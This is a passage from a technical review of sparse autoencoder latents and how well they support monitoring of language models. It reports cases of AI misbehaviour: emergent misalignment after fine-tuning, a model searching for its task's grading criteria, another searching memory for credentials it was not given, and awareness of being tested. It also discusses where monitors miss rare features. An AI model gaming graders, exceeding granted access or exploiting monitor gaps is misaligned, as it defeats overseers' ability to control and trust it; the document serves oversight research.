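When the researchers ablated latents one at a time, few latents changed the next-token predictions in a consistent direction across prompts. The effects of the in-context learning latents were especially scattered, as one would expect if the word to copy or translate differs each time. Because positive and negative effects cancel, even an important latent could have an average effect close to zero. Averaging the absolute values avoids this.

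Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied simpler latents that each respond to a single word and its variants. For these latents, the natural output to measure is the model's logit for that word (its score before conversion to a probability). They tested 208 layers across seven combinations of model and dictionary. In 178 of those layers, ablating the latents lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating the controls did.

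When active, the controls had an average activation within a factor of two of the tested latents'. Cho and colleagues don't describe matching the controls for firing rate, although they average the effects only over tokens where the latent is active. They chose latents whose decoder directions closely matched the model's vector for a word, and this match might guarantee some effect on that word's logit. The effect was still significant in eight of the nine cases they tested against controls with a similar match.

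Significant effects were often small. For latents that respond to content nouns, ablation lowered the word's logit by 0.063 on average, reducing its odds by about 6%. For latents that respond to numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which reduces the odds by about 41%.

The effect of ablating a latent also depends on its layer. On Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter, so ranking latents from different layers by their effect on the final logit would favour late ones. Ablations in early layers disrupted the layers that followed more, perhaps partly because more layers follow them.

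Some of the differences came from the dictionaries. Cho and colleagues compared latents for the same words in two dictionary families on the same Gemma models. Ablating latents from BatchTopK dictionaries disrupted later layers more than ablating latents from Google's Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU. But when they changed only the activation function in a separate comparison, ablations had a larger effect under JumpReLU than under TopK, so they suspect that other aspects of training explain the difference between the families. Ablating a latent from one dictionary may therefore have a large effect even if ablating its counterpart in another has little.

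### Well-matched latents that never fire

Researchers who know a feature's direction often count the feature as found if some latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether such latents respond to the feature. The main test used a tiny artificial model that represents 22 features in eight dimensions, and dictionaries of 128 latents. In a well-trained dictionary, all 22 features had a match, but two of the matched latents never fired when their feature was present. In a poorer dictionary, 3 of the 18 matched latents never fired for their feature.

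The two failures in the better dictionary happened because the model stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the dictionary learned one latent for each pair. That latent fires only for the feature on its positive side. The usual test ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counts the latent as a match for both features. Keeping the sign would have ruled out these two matches, whose cosines were close to −1.

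Forcing such a latent to a negative value still changed the model's output for the other feature, so a latent that is useless for detecting a feature can be useful for controlling it.

Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, 77% of matches in a poor dictionary. That figure covers all 22 best matches in an earlier run, 17 of which were silent latents, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having a cosine above 0.9. On GPT-2, Bal tested 83 concepts and found seven matches, one of which never fired. These samples are too small to estimate how common the problem is in real dictionaries, but they show that when a latent matches in direction, one still needs to check whether it fires.

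### The token at which researchers measure

A latent can fire on thousands of tokens, and its effect may differ at each one. Researchers usually measure the effect at the token where the latent fires most strongly. Noël points out that this token depends on the dictionary, so studies that compare two dictionaries often measure effects at different tokens.

Even among the six dictionaries that Noël trained from the same initial weights, two dictionaries had the same strongest token for only 13.9% of latents on Gemma-2-2B. Choosing at random from the tokens where each latent fires would give 3.5%. Pairs of dictionaries that Google had released for this model agreed on 30–48% of matched latents. Using more text lowers agreement because there are more tokens to choose from. When Noël increased the text sixteenfold, agreement among the six dictionaries fell from 18.1% to 10.0%.

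Noël then estimated how much of the variation in measured effects came from latents mattering more in some dictionaries than in others. Noël measured the same latents twice, first at each dictionary's own strongest tokens and then at tokens shared by all six dictionaries. The last column uses a second rule for choosing shared tokens, which left somewhat fewer latents.

| Model | Each dictionary's own tokens | Shared tokens | Shared tokens, second rule |
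|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% | 6.3% |

Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries therefore came from measuring at different tokens. The first rule for choosing shared tokens tends to select those where every dictionary's latent fires fairly strongly, which could make the dictionaries look more alike than they are. The second rule also allows tokens that only some dictionaries rank highly, as long as the latent fires in all six. On Gemma-3-1B, part of the improvement disappeared under the second rule.

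Only latents that fire in the same places in every dictionary have shared tokens. With the first rule, such latents made up 55% of those Noël evaluated on Gemma-2-2B and 35% on Gemma-3-1B. The dictionaries may differ more on the rest.

In an earlier analysis of Gemma-2-2B, 67.4% of the variation came from differences between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary, so measuring at a single token is unreliable even for one dictionary. Researchers could instead average over many tokens on which the latent fires, and use the same tokens for every dictionary they compare. The ablation test by Borobia and colleagues had a separate problem, because it measured at tokens where most latents were probably inactive.

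### Firing rate and the size of an ablation

Frequent latents also tend to fire more strongly. In Noël's data, ablating a latent from the most frequent tenth moved the activation vector by a median distance of 14.8, compared with 3.6 for the rarest tenth. A larger effect could therefore simply come from a larger change to the vector.

Noël tested this by comparing the rarest tenth of latents in a trained dictionary with equally rare latents in a random dictionary. Each latent's effect was the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation. The typical effect of the trained latents was 0.68 times that of the random ones, but 1.69 times after dividing each divergence by the distance the vector moved. Both results were statistically significant, so the same 75 latents support opposite conclusions about whether rare trained latents matter more than random ones. After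 correcting for distance, firing rate no longer predicted a latent's effect in either dictionary.

Dividing by distance may be an incomplete correction, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. If the model were equally sensitive to two latents that moved the vector by 14.8 and 3.6, the first would have about 17 times the effect of the second, and still about four times the effect after dividing by distance.

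The uncorrected effect is the better measure for deciding whether to drop a latent, because dropping it removes its whole contribution to the model's output. The corrected effect indicates how sensitive the model is to the latent's direction. Both are measured only on tokens where the latent fires, so a rule that averages over all tokens would still rank most rare latents near the bottom.

### Training on the model's output

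Instead of correcting the score afterwards, researchers can train the dictionary to preserve what affects the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replace the model's activation vector with the dictionary's reconstruction and run the remaining layers. Let $y$ be the original next-token predictions and $\hat{y}$ the predictions after the replacement. An end-to-end SAE minimises

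$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The training loss has no term for reconstructing the activation vector, so the dictionary could produce the right predictions through unusual computations in the later layers. To discourage this, a second version adds to this loss the squared difference between the original and altered activations in all later layers. The table compares three dictionaries for a middle layer of GPT-2. The last column shows how much each dictionary raises the model's next-token loss above its normal value of 3.139.

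| Training loss | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end dictionaries preserve the model's predictions as well as standard ones do, with about half as many active latents or fewer. This fits the earlier example, where a standard dictionary used 593 latents for a cluster that an end-to-end one covered with two.

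Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The plain end-to-end version also reproduced the later layers' activations poorly, and its latents varied greatly with the random seed. The version with the extra term largely avoided both problems, and its latents scored at least as well as standard ones on automated measures of interpretability.

Braun and colleagues treat having fewer live latents as an advantage, which makes sense if the missing ones were duplicates or affected only reconstruction. But they count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire for 500,000 tokens, and a latent that fires once per million tokens has a 61% chance of staying silent that long. Rare features could therefore account for some of the difference. The KL term also gives rare features little weight because it is an average over web text.

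### Choosing active latents by gradient

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep the usual reconstruction loss but change which latents may fire. Their gradient SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the highest values of

$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \ell|\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's next-token loss and $\beta$ is 100,000. Suppose one latent has an activation of 1 and a slope $|\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \ell|$ of 0.00005, and another has an activation of 3 and a slope of zero. The first scores 6 and the second scores 3, so the weaker latent takes priority.

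On GPT-2, with 32 active latents per token, 34% of latents were dead, compared with 43% in an ordinary TopK dictionary. The reconstructions also raised the model's loss slightly less than TopK's did. When Olmo and colleagues steered the model with individual latents, the probability of each latent's associated words rose, on average, more than five times as much as with TopK latents. Three human raters found the two kinds of latents about equally interpretable.

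The steering test defines a latent's associated words as the words its decoder direction points towards most directly. It therefore favours latents with an immediate effect on the next word over those that later layers use in more complicated ways. A latent for deception might well belong to the second group. The dictionaries were also trained on only about 14 million tokens, too few for very rare features.

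Using the dictionary takes extra computation because each activation vector needs its own gradient. That gradient also depends on which token actually came next, so a latent may fire partly because of information the model did not have when it produced the activation. This would make the dictionary awkward to use as a monitor.

Olmo and colleagues included end-to-end dictionaries in their comparison. These had the fewest dead latents, at 29%, but the raters found their latents slightly less interpretable. Their median latent fired on 1.10% of tokens, compared with 0.43% for TopK and 0.24% for the gradient SAE. Olmo and colleagues also note that individual end-to-end latents seem to influence the output less than standard ones. They cite Lee and Heimersheim's suggestion that end-to-end training exploits directions outside the normal range of activations. A dictionary can evidently preserve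 the output with fewer latents even if each latent doesn't have a strong effect of its own.

### Matching the score to the decision

The best-supported method for finding the latents behind a particular answer is to multiply activation by gradient on each token, average over prompts of the same kind, and confirm the top candidates by ablation. The evidence for this comes mainly from short factual questions and simple tasks, where the output measured was the probability or accuracy of the answer. For finding latents involved in a whole task, consistent firing on examples of that task is a first filter that takes little compute, as long as an ablation with matched controls follows. For preserving next-token predictions on web text with few active latents, the best-supported choice is end-to-end training with the extra term for later layers.

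These results do not justify dropping latents during training for scoring low on general text. No experiment compared a latent's score partway through training with its effect in the finished dictionary. The experiments also did not test whether attribution on web text predicts effects on very different text, such as conversations in which a model deceives its user. The limited overlap between two questions about the same passage suggests that attribution might predict those effects poorly.

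As suggested for the distilled core's rule, engineers should score latents for a rare feature only where those latents fire, on text that contains the feature. They should also measure attribution to an output that reflects the behaviour of concern, such as the probability of a false statement. Even then, low attribution would be a poor reason to drop a latent that someone wants for monitoring. A latent can reliably indicate that a feature is present without affecting the model's next output, so its value as a detector needs a separate test.

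## Whether dictionaries keep the features oversight needs

Researchers have already used latents to oversee language models, including latents for toxic characters, manipulation and bypassing security rules. These successes show that dictionaries can contain features a supervisor needs, but not how many such features are missing, because researchers can only report on latents that a dictionary has learned. Tests that start from a list of known concepts give better evidence of what is missing.

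### Latents that helped researchers oversee models

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for its cause in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a TopK dictionary of 2.1 million latents on 136 billion tokens of the kind of text used to pre-train the model. Only 64 latents fire on each token, so an average latent fires on about one token in 33,000.

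"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" measured each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by the increase. It steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, and eventually chose the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making too many responses incoherent. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which in ordinary text activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering against it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

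The change in the latent's average activation separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. It also gave early warning, since the activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. However, the latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on flawed data written by people, although some of those models gave malicious answers.

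Ranking latents by increased activity can miss important ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most, and found that reactivating several of them made misaligned models behave better.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked latents by attribution instead. They collected 35 pairs of answers from a misaligned model, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. For an answer with loss gradient $\mathbf{g}$, they scored latent $i$ on each token of the prompt by

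$$\delta_i = -(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation vector and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ its average over many prompts. A positive score means that the latent's direction made the answer more likely. They averaged the scores over tokens and took the difference between the misaligned and aligned answers. The 100 latents with the largest differences included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 with the largest differences in activity.

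This score depends only on the decoder direction, not on whether the latent fires. A highly ranked latent may therefore be useful for steering but useless as a detector, like the silent latents that Bal found.

Persona latents may be unusually easy for a dictionary to learn. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open-weight models. When they searched a million web documents for related text, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fiction contains many examples of such characters, but ordinary web text probably contains far fewer examples of a model noticing that it is being tested.

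A dictionary also helped in Anthropic's 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective, though it may not have been necessary. Sam Marks, who worked on the audit, later wrote that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good baseline for the task. He concluded that training data were easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised.

By 2026, Anthropic was using latents in its safety assessments. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, lists them among the practical tools Anthropic tried for investigating behaviour. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic used them to monitor training. Anthropic trained a dictionary on a snapshot of the model from post-training, the later stages that shape its behaviour as an assistant. To find latents for a concept, such as deception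 or awareness of being tested, an automated system compared pairs of texts with and without that concept. Anthropic then flagged any training transcript on which one of these latents had a maximum activation in the top 1% of a calibration set.

In one flagged transcript, the model searched a file system for the criteria used to grade its task while a latent for strategic manipulation was active. Flagging transcripts by a latent's maximum activation suits rare latents, because one strong activation is enough, whereas an average over tokens would dilute it. It also produces false alarms. If ordinary transcripts resemble the calibration set, each latent flags about 1% of them, and ten latents that fire independently would flag almost 10%. Anthropic therefore used Claude to group the flagged transcripts and discard groups where, for example, the model was only reading about manipulation.

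### How common a concept has to be

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured how a concept's frequency affects whether a dictionary has a latent for it. They trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and chose 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt and had it describe the five latents that fired most strongly at the end of the prompt. A person then judged whether any description specifically indicated the concept.

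In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The last column of the table applies this rule to the reported numbers of dead latents.

| Latents in dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | slightly under 1 in 1 million tokens |
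| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | slightly under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | slightly under 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, and the frequency threshold fell by about the same factor. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the training data would have to grow in proportion.

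Some of the dead latents may have been rare rather than useless. Templeton and colleagues checked 10 million tokens, and a latent that fires on average once per 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of staying silent over that many.

A dictionary can lack a latent for a concept the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Combinations of latents may still represent the missing concepts. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but someone looking for a single latent to monitor would not find one.

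This relationship is a rough guide for oversight. The researchers chose concepts that a single word can express and counted how often that word appeared, but deception can occur without any characteristic word. The dictionary's training data also closely resembled the model's, so some rare concepts may have had no latent because the model had never learned them, although this cannot explain the missing boroughs.

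### Why reconstruction does not reveal the loss

Artificial data avoid this ambiguity because all their features are known. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues where features fired at unequal rates, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. The features pointed in random directions, and all had the same distribution of strengths when active. Matryoshka found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

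The distribution of firing rates explains why leaving out most features can have so little effect on reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues spread the rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$. The share of all activations that comes from features with a rate above $p$ is therefore, on average,

$$\frac{10^{-1.2} - p}{10^{-1.2} - 10^{-5.5}}$$

The most common 8% of features each fire on more than 2.9% of inputs, and together they account for 55% of all activations. The most common 43% account for 98.6%. Because all features are about equally strong when active, a dictionary could leave out the other 57% and the variance explained would barely change.

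Rarity was only part of the problem in this test. The percentages may not apply to language models, because real features are unlikely to point in random directions or occur independently. But the effect of rarity on reconstruction does not depend on those details. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

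### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested dictionaries on the oversight task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. A request was still labelled harmful if a jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass the model's safety training) got the model to comply. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested how well these generalised to 3,850 examples from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. Some harmless examples contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count.

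Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, were nearly perfect, even on the new datasets. No single latent could separate the training examples. A classifier that used about 20 latents could separate them, and it also worked on new examples from the same datasets, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new datasets.

The disadvantage extends beyond harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks. Latents gave no consistent advantage, even when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels contained errors.

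Marks disputes what such comparisons show about dictionaries, arguing that a classifier limited to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe even if the dictionary captured every feature perfectly. Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, replied that such a large gap still implies that the dictionary failed to find the right concepts. He added that harmful intent might not be a single concept in the model.

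Another result supports Nanda's view that the dictionary is part of the problem. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation vector, without limiting the number of latents. These probes also did significantly worse on the new datasets than probes on the original activations. The dictionary had therefore discarded some of the relevant information, and choosing different latents from it could not recover that information.

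### Training on narrower data

The dictionary might have missed this information because its training data contained few conversations. Smith and colleagues trained their original dictionary for the chat model on web text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. Fine-tuning the dictionary on real chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probes. Training a new one entirely on chat data worked about as well, so they recommend fine-tuning, which is easier.

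They also tried resampling some of the latents before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones were already in use and could not adapt to chat. This made no significant difference to detection and slightly reduced average interpretability. Adding the prompts they used to train the harmful-intent classifiers didn't help either. So a shortage of free latents or relevant examples doesn't seem to explain the rest of the gap, although the fine-tuning was short and new latents may have needed longer to learn.

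### Weighting the loss towards rare failures

Engineers could also keep the same data but give more weight to badly reconstructed tokens. One way is to replace the average loss with a tilted loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\,\ell(x)}\big]$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the loss on one token, and $t$ sets how strongly the tokens with the highest loss dominate the objective. As $t$ approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary average loss. Otherwise, each token's gradient gets a weight proportional to $e^{t\,\ell(x)}$.

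Suppose $t$ is 1, a typical token has a loss of 1, and the loss rises to 5 on tokens where a missing feature occurs. Each of those tokens then gets about 55 times ($e^4$) the weight of a typical one. A feature that occurs once per million tokens would affect training about as much as one that occurs once per 18,000 tokens under the ordinary loss. The extra weight would fall as the dictionary learned the feature.

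But this weighting favours features that cause large errors, which may not be the ones a supervisor needs. If the missing feature raised the loss on its tokens only from 1 to 1.5, those tokens would get 1.65 times the usual weight. Noise could also dominate training, because one vector with a loss of 20 would outweigh 100 million typical ones. Engineers would probably have to cap the weights.

Directly correcting for firing rate avoids this dependence on the size of the error. BeFOND makes this correction when it updates the decoder, and on artificial data it detected the rarest quarter of features almost as well as features in general. BeFOND also makes several other changes, so this result does not show how much the correction alone would help an ordinary dictionary.

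### Using a larger dictionary

Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts but also split common ones more finely. A single latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Someone monitoring the whole concept in the largest dictionary would need to find all eleven.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of latents in image dictionaries could represent concepts. For each labelled attribute, such as a bird's striped belly, they selected a small group of latents and counted the attribute as detected if any latent in the group fired. They then made pairs of images that differed in one attribute and checked whether its group switched on when they added the attribute and off when they removed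 it.

Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes offer the best trade-off. A larger dictionary can match labels better simply because it has more latents that happen to fire on the right images, perhaps because of the background. The researchers subtracted the matching score of an untrained dictionary of the same size to correct for chance, but that does not remove real correlations with the background.

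These results concern labelled attributes in images, so they do not rule out using large dictionaries to find rare features in language models. They do mean that a supervisor should test a newly found latent by changing only the property of the input that it is supposed to detect.

### Scoring latents on different reference data

If a dictionary already contains a useful latent, changing the reference data may be enough to keep it. Take again the latent that fires once per million web tokens with a squared activation of 25, and so scores 0.000025 for reconstruction. If it fires once per hundred tokens in transcripts from safety audits, its importance there is

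$$10^{-2} \times 25 = 0.25$$

The same latent scores 10,000 times higher on audit transcripts than on web text. With a cut-off of 0.001, a rule based on web text would drop it, while one based on audit transcripts would easily keep it.

The reference data don't have to consist entirely of audit transcripts. If transcripts make up a fraction $m$ of the tokens, the latent's score is

$$I(m) = (1-m) \times 0.000025 + m \times 0.25$$

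It passes the cut-off once $m$ exceeds about 0.4%. To match a common latent that scores 0.01 on both kinds of text, it would need an $m$ of about 4%.

OpenAI's persona latents show how changing the data affects a ranking. In the first step of their search, Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much fine-tuning had increased their activity on 44 test prompts. They repeated this step using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead.

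| Latent | Rank on test prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

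The top four latents stayed in the top 100 with either dataset, so the researchers could have found them without a test that already revealed the misbehaviour. But two of the ten latents fell out of the top 1,000, so they would not have reached the steering stage. Combining the candidates from both datasets would have kept all ten.

Rescoring on audit transcripts would also give high scores to latents for the transcripts' format or technical vocabulary. Templeton and colleagues reduced a similar problem in their searches by keeping latents that fired on every prompt about a concept and excluding those that also fired on contrasting prompts. Engineers could likewise compare audit transcripts with ordinary conversations in the same format.

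Rescoring also cannot recover a latent that resampling has already overwritten, so the relevant text has to be in the dictionary's training data too.

### Known and unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the negative results mostly come from tasks where the concept is already specified. For such tasks, a probe can use the original activations, which contain more information than a dictionary's reconstruction of them. Dictionaries are more useful for finding out which concepts matter. For example, one study used latents to find which properties of a model's responses predicted people's preferences in training data, and found that people often preferred toxic responses.

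Discovery also requires less accuracy from a latent than monitoring does. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that people prefer toxic responses, they can label the responses for toxicity and test that hypothesis without using the latent again. The latent can miss many toxic responses and still lead them to the right hypothesis, but a monitor that relied on it would miss those responses.

The DeepMind researchers used their dictionary in a similar way. From its latents, they learned that the harmful and harmless datasets differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets, and they removed these differences before comparing classifiers. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without a dictionary could also identify such problems, so dictionaries still need to be compared with simpler methods for this purpose.

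Marks proposes a third use for dictionaries, which is overseeing a known kind of reasoning when nobody has data that isolate it. He attributes more of interpretability's expected value to this use than to finding unanticipated problems, which he puts at only about 35%. For example, a model might say what it believes to be true, or what it expects the user to believe. If the two always agree in the available examples, a probe cannot learn to tell them apart, but a person might recognise separate latents for them. Another commenter doubted that this problem would be common in practice, since researchers could put as much effort into collecting better examples as into interpretability.

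Probes for known concepts can also be unreliable. Anthropic built a probe to detect when Claude Mythos Preview was aware of being tested, by comparing prompts that described a situation as a test with prompts that did not. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the results of another method, in which a model describes activations in words. Those descriptions can also be wrong, so the weak correlation does not show which method was at fault.

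If Peng and colleagues are right, losing a latent matters least when someone can train a probe to replace it, and most when nobody has thought of the feature. Engineers can't collect reference data for a feature they haven't thought of, but they can collect transcripts from situations where problems are likely, such as long tasks with little supervision, and keep latents that are much more active there than in ordinary use. The persona search on fine-tuning data suggests this approach could work, although the researchers in that case already knew which models were misaligned.

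### Do training scores predict usefulness for oversight?

None of these studies compares a latent's importance score during the dictionary's training with its later usefulness to a supervisor. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation of how post-training changed Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers measured how much each latent's activation had changed and how steering with it affected misaligned actions. They struggled to find a clear correlation between the two, and the effects of individual latents often changed over post-training. These findings concern changes in the language model rather than the dictionary, but they are a reason not to assume that a latent's score at one stage will predict its role at another.

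A latent's causal effect can also be a poor guide to its value for monitoring. In one transcript, a latent for unsafe and risky code was active when Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given. Steering strongly towards that latent made the model search less, because it more often refused to continue. Steering away from it also reduced the searching, because the model used ordinary methods instead. A rule that kept only latents that promote bad behaviour might therefore drop this one, even though its activity gave a useful warning.

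The indirect evidence suggests only that a low score on web text is not a good reason to drop a latent. Most low-scoring latents may still be useless, like those in the largely meaningless cluster that Bricken and colleagues found. To estimate how many useful latents a rule discards, researchers would need to save the dictionary before each round of resampling or removal and test the discarded latents on labelled examples of deception, test awareness and other properties of concern.
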